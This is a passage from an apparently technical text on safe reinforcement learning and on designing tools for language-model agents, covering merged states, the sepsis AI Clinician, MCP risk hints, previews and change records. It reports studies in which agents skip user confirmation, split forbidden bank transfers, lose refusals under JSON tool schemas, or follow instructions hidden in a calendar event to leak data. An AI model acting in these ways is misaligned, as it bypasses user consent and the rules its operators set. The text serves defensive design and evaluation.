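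The obvious fix is a penalty for soiling a rug, which the designers can set themselves or estimate from people's feedback. If the penalty is 5, crossing a rug is worth −9, so the best route differs between the two kinds of room and none of the five criteria allows the merge. But if the designers add the penalty without adding the variable, the robot can learn only an average over both kinds of room. Crossing is then worth −4 − 0.3 × 5 = −5.5 and the detour −6, so the robot still crosses in every room, even though its training penalised it for every rug it soiled. With the variable, it detours only where there is a rug, and takes an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6 steps.

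| Rug variable | Penalty in the reward | Route learned | Average steps | Rugs soiled per 100 rooms | Steps plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Always direct | 4 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Yes | No | Always direct | 4 | 30 | 5.5 |
| No | Yes | Always direct | 4 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Detour around rugs | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The third robot is easy to mistake for a well-trained one. Its average of 5.5 is the best any policy can achieve with those inputs, so its learning curve levels off just as a successful agent's would. A sensor that detected rugs by their drag on the wheels would detect a rug only once the robot was already on it.

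Designers who notice the stains may decide that the penalty is too low. Once it exceeds 6⅔, the average penalty is more than 2 and the robot takes the detour in every room. The stains stop, but 70% of the detours are unnecessary, and the robot averages 6 steps instead of the 4.6 it would average if it detoured only where needed.

### Keeping the variables a harm depends on

Designers can also account for harm separately from reward by using a *constrained* MDP, which adds a cost function C(s, a) that measures harm and a limit on the expected total cost. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) defines a way to merge states that preserves these costs. Two states may share a group only if every action has the same cost in both and the same chance of leading to each group. This is the same-model criterion with cost in place of reward. A designer who wants one compact state for both reward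 and harm can require grouped states to match on both reward and cost.

To find the variables to keep, Simão and colleagues start with those that appear in the cost function, add every variable that influences them, and repeat until none are left to add. For the box-pushing robot, this keeps the positions of the robot and the rug but not the destination of the box. The safety model may also need to include past events. In one of their examples, a robot arm can overheat, so the model needs to include how often the motor ran in the last hour.

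The AlwaysSafe algorithm uses the small safety model alongside the full state. A policy computed in the safety model has the same expected cost in the real environment, so it stays within the limit from the first training episode. This policy may be inefficient because it ignores everything that affects only the reward. The algorithm therefore searches for a better policy over the full state, but adopts one only if it would stay within the limit under every model of the environment that fits the data so far.

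Simão and colleagues ran AlwaysSafe 100 times in each of three small environments, and every version stayed within the cost limit throughout. In a grid where the agent walks near a cliff, an earlier algorithm for constrained problems exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes. However, the cost in that grid depended on both of the agent's coordinates, so the safety model was no smaller than the full one.

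The limit applies to the average, so individual episodes can exceed it. Simão and colleagues' supplement describes the best permitted policy in the cliff grid, which picks one of two paths at random. Always taking the shorter path would break the limit. A limit is also a poor substitute for the missing variable. Suppose the box-pushing robot may soil at most 0.1 rugs per room on average. Without a rug variable, its best policy is to cross in a random third of rooms, which averages 5⅓ steps and still soils ten rugs per hundred rooms. With the variable, it soils none and averages 4.6 steps.

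AlwaysSafe also needs someone to supply the safety model, and a designer who never thought of rugs would leave them out of it. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) starts without a safety model. The agent discovers unsafe states by entering them. A program then divides the state space into boxes and labels each one safe or unsafe. Every unsafe state the agent has met must lie in an unsafe box, but some safe states may be put there too, up to a chosen rate. Neighbouring boxes merge if they have the same label and similar transitions, so the boxes stay small near danger and become larger elsewhere. The program uses them to build small simulations of the ways the agent could reach harm, and the agent practises in these. In preliminary experiments, this reduced safety violations by an average of 40.3% compared with standard algorithms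 and 29.1% compared with earlier related methods, with similar reward.

This agent has to cause a harm before it can learn to avoid it, and the boxes can divide only the variables it records. If the box-pushing robot used this method without a rug variable, it would treat the direct route as unsafe in every room after soiling one rug, and would always take the detour.

### Experiments with the inputs

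Engineers usually choose inputs by experience and trial. In an early systematic comparison, *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) trained four simulated robots with different sets of inputs, using ten random starting points for each set. For the three robots that moved along the ground, raw readings from the joints and a motion sensor gave the slowest learning on average. Adding the robot's height and velocity helped noticeably. Contact sensors on the feet, which engineers consider essential for conventional walking controllers, made little difference. Adding the robot's horizontal position slowed learning sharply, but adding a clock and random numbers did no visible harm.

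Kim and Ha then automated the choice. Their program replaces one input at a time with random values from its usual range and measures the reward. If the reward doesn't fall, the program removes the input. For a one-legged hopping robot, randomizing the horizontal velocity cut the score from 1,051 to 529, but randomizing the horizontal position raised it to 1,451. This is a sensible way to speed up learning but risky for safety, because it selects inputs only by their effect on the written reward. The program would remove the rug variable from a robot whose reward counted only steps.

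Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, trained 110 agents to inspect a spacecraft. Each agent steers a small craft around a larger one until it has inspected 99 points on the larger craft's surface, and it can inspect a point only when the Sun lights it. The reward is 0.1 per new point, with a penalty for using fuel and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Every agent receives its position and velocity. The researchers had also designed three compact sensors: a count of the points inspected, the angle of the Sun, and the direction of the nearest cluster of uninspected points. An input for each of the 99 points would have shown what remained most directly, but it would have made the network much larger and tied it to one arrangement of points. The researchers trained ten agents with each combination of the three sensors and used the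 remaining thirty to compare frames of reference. The choice of frame mattered little. The figures below are averages over the middle half of the results.

| Added sensors | Episodes with all 99 points inspected | Points inspected | Fuel use (m/s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 98.7 | 13.6 | 8.00 |
| Count | 4% | 90.1 | 56.3 | 3.26 |
| Sun angle | 16% | 90.9 | 8.2 | 7.55 |
| Direction | 58% | 96.3 | 9.5 | 8.21 |
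| Count and Sun angle | 0% | 85.8 | 52.8 | 3.22 |
| Count and direction | 28% | 92.4 | 4.8 | 8.70 |
| Sun angle and direction | 71% | 98.3 | 3.2 | 9.32 |
| All three | 48% | 96.8 | 5.2 | 8.98 |

Adding the count lowered the success rate whatever other sensors the agent had. This effect would have been hard to predict, because the count is accurate and related to the task. Kim and Ha suspect that an input does damage when it dominates early learning but is irrelevant later. In the spacecraft results, the count sped up learning during the first million training steps, but with some combinations of sensors, learning had stalled by the second million. This fits their explanation but does not prove it.

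The agents with both the Sun angle and direction sensors earned the highest reward, 9.32, because they saved so much fuel, but the agents with no added sensors completed more inspections. An engineer who chose the sensors by total reward would therefore have chosen a less thorough inspector, which matters if an uninspected point could hide a crack. The published measures do not count collisions separately, so they cannot show which sensors helped the agents avoid them.

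An extra input can help an agent by making information it already has easier to use. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island without stepping into water. The agent received an image of the whole grid, so it could observe every water cell and no states were aliased. Yet early penalties led it to underrate almost every position, and it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers added one number, the distance to the nearest water, the agent learned to reach the goal.

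Engineers rarely have such a distance available, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it from the agent's experience. For each state, this network gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state in one step, in two, and so on up to a fixed horizon. They added these probabilities to the inputs of several existing safety algorithms and ran each on four simulated tasks with five random starting points. With Constrained Policy Optimization, a robot hand learning to turn a pen dropped it 4,797 times during training instead of 6,667, while its reward rose from 4,154 to 7,176. On a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% and the total penalty for collisions fell from 2,715 to 1,997. Some gains were much smaller. Another algorithm more than doubled its driving success rate, but its collision penalty fell by less than 3%.

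Mani and colleagues acknowledge limitations in the estimate. The start of a long one-way track towards a hazard looks safe because the hazard is many steps away, and the network treats all harms as equally bad. It also learns only from events that end the episode or appear in the cost signal, so an unrecorded soiled rug would not affect it.

### Four-hour blocks in intensive care

Long time steps also merge states, because everything within a step becomes a single observation. The best-known example is a system for treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. In severe cases, called septic shock, the patient's blood pressure falls and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, and experts still disagree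 about how to balance the two treatments.

Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend doses. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) present it as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can draw useful recommendations from intensive-care data. The system learned from the records of 17,083 patients, which were split into 4-hour blocks, and assigned each block to one of 750 states (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the states came from k-means clustering, which groups blocks with similar measurements, and the system chose among 25 treatments in each state.

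Neither step guarantees that merged patients need the same treatment. Clustering groups patients by their measurements, whereas the criteria for safe merging compare rewards, transitions or the values of actions. Two patients can have similar readings overall but differ in the one that should decide the dose. The blocks also discard the order of events. For example, one patient's hourly blood pressure readings might be 75, 75, 55 and 55, and another's 55, 55, 75 and 75. Both average 65, the traditional minimum target, but the first patient is deteriorating and the second is recovering. If the state records only the average, the system must recommend the same dose for both.

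Published criticism has concentrated on the 4-hour blocks. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues objected that 4-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition, according to Sun and Tang's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025). In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that 1-hour steps changed the learned policy significantly. Even so, ten of the thirteen studies that Sun and Tang list used only 4-hour steps.

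Some later systems include more history. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) added clinicians' actions over the previous 12 hours to the state, but kept the 4-hour step. Its agent classified 69.9% of clinicians' actions as suboptimal with 99% confidence. That confidence depends on the state being adequate. A doctor may have acted on something the recorded variables omit, such as how the patient looked or what happened within the last hour, so a good decision could look like a mistake.

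Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same patients, with 38 variables per step and the same training procedure. A recurrent network summarised each patient's history, so the agent was not limited to the latest time step. With one of the two training set-ups, the policies trained with 1-hour and 2-hour steps performed best overall and were the most stable, but the pattern across step sizes was different with the other set-up. No patient received the recommended treatments, so the comparison relied on estimates from past records. Shorter steps make those estimates less certain because the method multiplies a probability ratio for every decision, and small errors accumulate. An 80-hour stay contains 20 decisions with 4-hour steps and 80 with 1-hour steps.

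The reward in these experiments was 100 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, so at every step size a survivor with permanent kidney damage counted the same as one who recovered fully.

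## Choosing which tools to expose and how to describe them

Engineers can give a language-model agent a new action without retraining the model by adding a tool and putting its description in the context. Their choice of tools limits the harm the agent can do and determines whether it has a harmless way to finish a job. It also limits what the agent can find out, because the agent needs a tool to look up a folder's owner or a link's target.

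### A shell or a set of narrow tools

A shell is a program that runs typed commands, and an agent with a shell can do nearly everything its user account can do. In the cloud-storage example, it could print the target of every link, see which files are open, or copy a folder and compare the copy with the original. An agent that can run such checks can tell most situations apart. But it can also delete a folder and everything in it with one short command, which usually prints nothing when it succeeds. A reviewer reading the tool list will see only "run a command", with no mention of deletion.

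A narrow tool does one job, such as moving a named folder to an archive. It prevents many harms, but it can also prevent useful checks. If the agent can only list and delete folders, and the listing omits links, the designer has created an aliasing problem, because the agent can't tell folders with links from folders without them. With a shell, it could have checked. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read widely but make changes only through narrow tools.

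Narrow tools also let the designer replace a dangerous action with a milder one:

| Job | Direct action | Milder action | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear an old folder | Delete it | Move it to an archive or the trash | Frees little or no space at first |
| Answer a customer | Send an email | Save a draft | A person has to send it |
| Correct a record | Overwrite it | Add a new version | Old versions pile up |
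| Update a web page | Replace the live page | Publish a private preview | A person has to approve it |

A milder action can make up for a missing signal. In the earlier folder example, blind deletion is worth 0.58 per folder, because 2% of deletions destroy live data, with a penalty of 20 each. If the agent moves folders to the trash instead, and having to restore a wrong one carries a penalty of 2, the blind policy is worth 0.98 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.94, and a perfect link flag would add only 0.04. If people notice only half the mistakes before the trash empties, the average penalty per mistake is 11 and the value falls to 0.76.

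The milder tool gives no such protection if the agent also has a shell with permission to delete. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, add that an attacker can make an agent with an unrestricted shell send out private data by hiding a single instruction in text the agent will read, such as a calendar event.

### Limiting reach and naming the target

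An agent's credentials, the keys or tokens that identify it to other systems, limit it more firmly than any tool description. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that separately checks which tools a role may use and which records it may use them on. For example, a store manager's agent may search repair tickets, but only those of the manager's own stores.

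Designers disagree about whether an agent should see tools it isn't allowed to use. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) allows a server to list only the tools the caller has permission to use. Pan and Hou instead show all of a company's tools to every member and refuse forbidden calls, so that the agent can explain why an action is unavailable. With a shorter list, the agent has fewer wrong tools to choose from but may not realise that a colleague with different permissions could do the job.

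Required arguments can make the agent look something up before it acts. If a delete tool requires the folder's identifier and its expected owner, the agent has to look up the owner, and the server can refuse the call if the owner is wrong. A model may also make up an identifier. In Pan and Hou's test of a conventional interface, made-up identifiers caused errors in 14 of 50 tasks. Their own tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and search for the matching record. If one match scores high enough, the tool proceeds with it; otherwise, it returns the candidates. That works well for opening a repair ticket, but a high-scoring wrong match could delete the wrong folder, so a delete tool should show the agent the match first.

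Optional arguments are risky because the tool's author chose their default values without knowing the situation. *AI Agents on Client Sites* (Dubey, 2026) reports that on 29 November a publishing agent called a blog tool with its default settings. The tool deleted the old featured images of ten posts, which still used those images as banners.

### Previews and the six-verb design

A preview shows what a call would change without changing it. It can supply a missing signal at the best possible moment, just before the action. Pan and Hou make previews part of a sequence of six operations, which they call verbs:

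1. `semantic_search` finds records that match a description.
2. `resolve_candidates` settles on one of them, or asks the agent to choose.
3. `preview_action` returns the expected changes and a risk level.
4. `execute_action` makes the changes.
5. `verify_result` reads the records again and compares them with the request.
6. `recover_from_error` gives the cause of a failure and suggests a correction.

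For a ticket at the downtown branch, the search might return two branches with scores of 0.85 and 0.72. The agent picks one, and the preview returns a draft with a priority and an assigned worker. Read-only tools can skip most of these steps. Tools must always offer a preview if their effects are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's area.

The system also adjusts a tool's risk level, which ranges from 0 (low) to 3 (critical), for each call. For example, it adds one level if the call affects more than ten records or cannot be undone. It subtracts one if the call affects a single record, and another if the call stays within the caller's own store. Calls at level 2 or above need approval. If a level-2 tool irreversibly deletes one record in the caller's own store, the call's level is 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1. The call then runs without approval, even if the record is the last copy, unless the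 tool's definition separately requires approval.

Pan and Hou tested one mid-range model, MiniMax-M2.7, on the same 50 tasks with conventional tools and with their own. With their tools, success rose from 64% to 88%, errors from made-up identifiers fell from 14 to 2, and tasks that needed human help fell from 11 to 3. The average task took 4.6 seconds instead of 3.1 and used 2,520 tokens (units of text) instead of 1,840, an increase of 680. However, the paper's separate analysis of overhead lists a saving of 680 tokens per task.

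These results support the package as a way to get work done, but the test did not measure harm prevented. The results also do not show how much the previews contributed, because the two interfaces differed in many ways. The designers ran the test on their own system, where only 25 of the 85 tools offer a preview.

### Four hints and who reads them

MCP divides the work between a *server*, which provides tools, and a *host*, the application that runs the model and forwards its calls. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of arguments. It may also carry four true-or-false labels about risk:

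| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if omitted | What a host might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems or people | True | Treat its output with suspicion |

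By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy things. These labels are hints meant mainly for the host. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model chooses tools almost entirely by name and description. A warning meant to influence the agent therefore belongs in the description, in specific terms such as "also deletes the files that links point to".

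Most hosts ignore the destructive hint too. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source hosts and toolkits for building them. In 39 of them, the hint made no difference to an ordinary call. Some ask the user before every call regardless of the hint, but 32 of the 41 have no approval step by default. About 90% of the destructive tools that servers provide have no confirmation step of their own either.

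Many servers do fill in the hints, but the labels carry little information. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry. At least one hint appeared on 74.0% of the tools, or 52.8% after excluding a single publisher that accounted for 45.0% of the collection. Only 3.1% of all tools were labeled destructive without also being labeled read-only, which would make the destructive label inapplicable.

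### Useful vocabulary or no security?

Under the standard, hosts should distrust hints from any server they do not trust. The server's author writes the hints and nobody checks them, so a tool can carry the read-only label and still delete files. When the maintainers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use information it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each host decide how much to rely on it.

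A shared vocabulary could let hosts apply sensible rules to thousands of tools without studying each one. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect by pairing a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. If every application asked for approval unless a tool's hints declared it safe, that figure would fall to 5.4%. But for tools that looked destructive and were not, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and with so many interruptions, users may stop reading the questions.

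But this rule fails when a server is dishonest or careless. If it wrongly labels a tool "read-only", the user won't be asked for a confirmation that was needed, whereas a false "destructive" label only adds an unnecessary question. Developers of autonomous agents often regard confirmations as friction and prefer a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. The maintainers take the sounder position, recommending hints for prompts and policies, and sandboxes or network controls wherever someone needs a guarantee. A company can rely on hints for servers it runs itself, but they will not stop an attacker.

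A delete tool carries the same hint whether the folder is ordinary or a link to live data, so even an accurate hint cannot help an agent or a user tell the two apart. Trofimov and Novikov point out that hints also cannot express whether an action can be undone or tested in a trial run. Risk depends on the combination of tools as well. An agent that can read private email, read web pages and send messages is open to data theft, though each tool may be harmless alone.

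Several proposals would extend the vocabulary. The maintainers listed five in March 2026, including `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`. The most developed proposal would label data as well as tools. Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a discussion thread, lists that proposal's labels for sensitive data, private data, signs of malicious activity and the data's source, with rules for carrying the sensitivity labels along as the agent works. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April for a group that reviews such ideas, adds a draft for "preflight checks" before a call and includes the question of whether hints should be able to change between calls. A hint that changed with the call could distinguish a link from a folder if the server checked the item first. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of another proposal because he could not see what a host would do differently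 with the new labels.

### How definitions change behaviour

A tool's definition can affect a model's behaviour even when the facts in it stay the same. Models usually receive definitions as a *schema*, a block of JSON that lists each argument and its type. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that this format weakens refusals. Llama 3.1-8B refused 58% of 400 harmful requests as a chatbot, but only 3% when an agent's role description, instructions and tool definitions were added.

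To find out which addition mattered, the researchers measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.927 for the chatbot, 0.891 with the role and instructions, and 0.740 after the tool definitions were also added. Lengthening the chatbot's prompt with harmless text lowered the score only to 0.916. Rewriting the definitions as plain text with the same meaning brought it back up to 0.885, while keeping the JSON but replacing its words with nonsense raised it only to 0.776. Two other small models showed the same pattern. The researchers then subtracted the activity associated with the JSON format while Llama was running, and refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%. A stronger correction made most of the output unusable.

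The proposed remedy, SafeKeep, has the model judge each request using plain-text tool definitions before the agent receives the usual JSON. Across four models, average refusals of harmful requests rose from 23.8% to 70.6%, and the success rate of injected instructions fell from 25.6% to 2.5%. The same check with JSON definitions raised refusals only to 45.0%, so the plain-text format accounted for about half of the improvement. However, half of the test requests were harmless, and the published averages imply that the share of those handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%.

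*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested whether models follow a rule once they can act. The rules of a simulated bank prohibited transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into smaller transfers. Across 1,500 runs, two models received the same prompts with either no tools, a transfer tool that allowed violations, or one that blocked them. The table shows how often the models attempted or made a forbidden transfer when they had a transfer tool.

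| Type of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it was a chatbot without tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had a transfer tool. Yu and colleagues do not say which of their two models this was. The prompt included the limit both times, so the model disregarded information it already had, and better information would not have been enough. A tool that added up recent transfers could have blocked the second one.

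A chatbot without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer, so its compliance is hard to compare with that of an agent that has them. Yu and colleagues report perfect compliance without tools in their abstract, yet Mistral without tools gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the emergency cases, the same rate at which it broke the rules with tools. They also infer that blocking stopped about half of Llama's violations on arithmetic requests, because Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with blocking but completed one in only 41% of runs without it. Blocking cannot explain that difference, since nothing blocked the transfers in the second group.

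A stricter format prevents some mistakes. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested a very small model (half a billion parameters) on eight software-repair tasks. The model received the same facts about its tools as prose, as a schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages. Over 276 runs, the average number of badly formed calls fell from 5.39 with prose to 3.72 with either schema. But the average number of well-formed calls that did not suit the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03, and the model completed no task under any condition.

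Results from such a small model are weak evidence about current agents, but the pattern matters for destructive tools. A badly formed deletion call fails and does no harm, but a well-formed call can delete the wrong folder, because a schema can require a folder identifier without ensuring that it belongs to the right folder.

### One delete tool, redesigned

A typical first attempt at a delete tool for the storage agent might look like this:

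```
delete(path, recursive=true, confirm=false)
"Deletes files and folders."
```

A better version splits the job in two:

```
preview_trash(folder_id, expected_owner)
"Lists everything that moving this folder to the trash would
affect: each item, its owner, its target if it is a link, and
any service that uses it. Changes nothing. 'Unknown' does not
mean safe. The plan_id it returns expires after 10 minutes."
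```

move_to_trash(plan_id)
"Moves the items in the plan to the trash for 30 days. Removes
links but leaves their targets alone. Frees no space until the
trash empties. Refuses if any item has changed since the preview,
or if the plan needs a person's approval and does not have it."
```

The agent has a tool for moving files to the trash instead of deleting them, but no tool for emptying the trash. A file trashed by mistake can be restored if someone notices within 30 days. The tool's description includes a warning that trashing files doesn't free space immediately, so an agent that urgently needs disk space can tell the user instead of looking for another way to delete files.

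The old tool accepted any path, including the top of the disk, and deleted everything below it by default. The new tool acts on a single named folder and won't run if the folder's owner is not the one the agent expected. Its credential gives it access only to the folders the company has assigned to the agent.

The agent gets a preview before every move, so it sees links and live services before it can act. The service field works only if someone has connected the storage system to the servers' settings, so the tool must be able to return "unknown".

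`move_to_trash` accepts only a plan number from the preview, so the agent cannot skip the preview or preview one folder and move another. When the tool is called, the server checks the caller's permission again and looks for changes since the preview, such as an edited file.

The old `confirm` argument offered little protection because the model could set it. When Yao and colleagues tested a similar tool, one model passed `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without asking the user. A model can also pass on a plan number without asking, so the preview informs the agent but does not count as consent. For folders that belong to someone else, the server requests the owner's approval through a separate web page and does nothing until the owner agrees.

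Each tool's hints should match its effects. The preview carries `readOnlyHint: true`, so a host that trusts the server can run it without asking anyone for approval. The move keeps `destructiveHint: true` because the items are permanently deleted after 30 days.

The company also has to withdraw the old tool and any shell whose credentials allow deletion. Otherwise, an agent whose `move_to_trash` call is rejected can still delete the folder directly.

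## What a tool should report after it acts

In many business systems, a tool's response confirms only that the system accepted the call. It leaves out the call's other effects, such as automatic changes to other records, so the agent may plan its next step using outdated information.

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the most direct test of this problem. It gave agents the same tasks and tools under two conditions, once with ordinary tool responses and once with a list of the database changes each call had caused.

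### A company with hidden rules

The simulated company runs on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing IT support, equipment and staff accounts. The agent has 108 tools that create, read, update and delete records. More than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows run in the background, and the agent receives no description of either. A business rule makes one immediate change, such as setting a column from the values in other columns. A workflow carries out several steps, sometimes across several systems.

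It does receive the company's policies. Nobody may have more than three active support cases at once, for example, and no asset may go to a user whose clearance level is below the level the asset requires. The trouble comes from automatic rules that alter the facts these policies depend on. Two of the workflows interact badly:

- If a user receives an asset and now has more than three, one workflow lowers the user's clearance by a level.
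- If a user's clearance changes, another workflow takes away any asset that requires more than the new level.

Suppose user X has clearance 3 and three laptops that each require level 2. The agent must give X two more devices, D and E, that each require level 3.

1. The agent looks up X and D, finds that both are at level 3, and assigns D. The tool returns a success message.
2. X now has four assets, so X's clearance drops to 2.
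3. D requires level 3, so the system takes D away from X.
4. The agent has no sign of either change. It assigns E, which X is no longer cleared to receive, and gets another success message.

The agent has received two success messages, but it has broken the policy and X doesn't have device D. The agent could have told the two situations apart by looking X up again before assigning E. But it had checked X's clearance one step earlier, and nothing in the tool's response gave it a reason to check again.

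A model that knew such systems well might guess what had happened. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict the database changes that a sequence of actions would cause. They scored each prediction by dividing the number of changes in both the predicted and actual lists by the number in either. The average score was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a single action, no model ever predicted the complete set of changes.

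### Plain responses against change records

A *change record* lists the old and new values of everything an action altered, including changes made by automatic rules. In World of Workflows, each entry also names the table and column. The record for D's assignment would show that X's clearance fell from 3 to 2. The agent would see this too late to help with D, but before deciding about E. The entries do not name the rule responsible, so the agent still has to work out why the clearance fell.

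Four models attempted 50 tasks under each condition. The tasks took 13 actions on average, and domain experts built them around sequences that trigger a violation. In the table, a safe success means the agent reached the goal, or correctly recognised that the task was impossible, without breaking a policy. The middle columns, calculated from the published success rates, show the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded but broke a policy.

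| Model | Safe success: plain | Safe success: change records | Success with a broken policy: plain | Success with a broken policy: change records | Cost per task: plain | Cost per task: change records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% | 20% | 18% | $0.14 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% | 32% | 26% | $0.41 | $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% | 28% | 28% | $1.79 | $3.60 |
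| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% | 18% | 22% | $3.08 | $5.00 |

Every model had more safe successes with change records. Across all four, the total rose from 10 to 37 out of 200, though with only 50 tasks per model, the smaller gains could be chance. Since the tasks, tools and models stayed the same, the plain responses must have lacked information the agents could use.

But most tasks still failed, and the best result was 30%. Successes that broke a policy hardly fell, from 49 to 47 out of 200. The records made the agents much more useful without making this kind of damage much rarer, which a company could easily miss if it looked only at the rise in safe successes.

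A separate test helps explain the remaining failures. Gupta and colleagues gave models a finished sequence of actions and asked which policy it had broken and which action was responsible. When there was only one violation, the models were right in 70–80% of cases with change records and 10–20% without them. With several violations, they did much worse and the average sequence grew from 53,000 to 109,000 tokens. So a model can find a violation in a change record when that is its only job, but it is less reliable when it also has to finish a task and keep track of a dozen changing records.

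Other failures had little to do with visibility. None of the models recognised the impossible tasks, although the prompt asked them to report such cases, and they rarely tried to reverse a violation. In these cases the models disregarded the signals they had, which supports the rival explanation that their reasoning was weak. The low percentages also reflect tasks designed as traps, so they do not measure how often agents break policies in ordinary office work.

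Compared with plain responses, change records made each task 1.6 to 2.9 times as expensive, but a company also pays for failed attempts. If the published costs are averages over all 50 tasks, the records lowered the cost per safe success from $7.00 to $2.93 for GPT-5.1 and from $44.75 to $12.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from $38.50 to $35.71 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Newer models on the same tasks

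Newer models have superseded all four. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 20 of the 50 tasks in October. With plain tool responses, safe success was 35% for GPT-5.6-Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash, 25% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 20% for Kimi-K3. The earlier models reached only 2–8%, but the comparison is rough because the newer test used fewer tasks and a different scaffold. The newer agents still broke a policy in 25–45% of runs.

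Gao and colleagues built a scaffold that learns the hidden rules, rather than testing change records. It keeps a ledger of what the agent knows about each record, and a program checks every proposed action against the company's policies before it runs. Other agents read past runs, guess which hidden rule could explain a surprising value, and test the guess in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, a run suggested that the system automatically raised an asset's cost when it was above $10,000. Trials below that amount disproved this and showed that the system altered the cost whenever someone created the asset.

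With the learned rules, the safe success rate rose to 65–80%, and the agents followed the policies in at least 95% of runs. Running costs rose by a factor of two to five.

The most useful result for tool design comes from removing parts of this scaffold. When Gao and colleagues removed the policy checks, safe success for GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 75% to 70%, a difference of one task. When they removed the learned rules, it fell to 40%. A policy check can only be as good as the facts it receives, so if the ledger has X at level 3 when the database has it at level 2, the program will approve the transfer of E.

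### Learn the rules or show the changes?

Gupta and colleagues argue that many companies cannot give agents change records, because detailed logs are expensive and slow and often require higher access rights than an agent should have. They would rather have agents learn the hidden rules, predict the effects of each action before taking it, and correct their model when a prediction fails. The results from Gao and colleagues show that this can work.

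Unlike a change record, a prediction also comes before the action, so an agent that knew about the clearance rule could have warned the user before assigning D.

A learned model goes out of date when the rules change. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on systems with many different sets of rules. After training on thousands of recorded changes, a version of Gemma scored 91.6 out of 100 at predicting changes in systems like those it had trained on. On unfamiliar systems it scored about 41, even with the relevant rules in its prompt. The researchers, most of them at ServiceNow, prefer to let the agent look up the current rules when it needs them. On the unfamiliar systems, GPT-5 scored 9.8 without the rules, 32.1 when it looked them up itself and 41.8 when it was given the relevant ones. This approach fails where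 the agent has no permission to read the rules. It also works poorly where two rules write to the same field and the result depends on the order in which they run.

In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on a small ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules and write down what they learned. The researchers then changed one rule, added another and finally switched one off, without announcing any of it. All three models they tested noticed the changed rule and the new one, but none dropped the rule that had been switched off, which had calculated the total for each line of an order. The models had each edited the fields that used to trigger that rule between one and eight times. The expected total failed to appear every time, but an agent can overlook an empty field more easily than a new value, which it has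 to explain.

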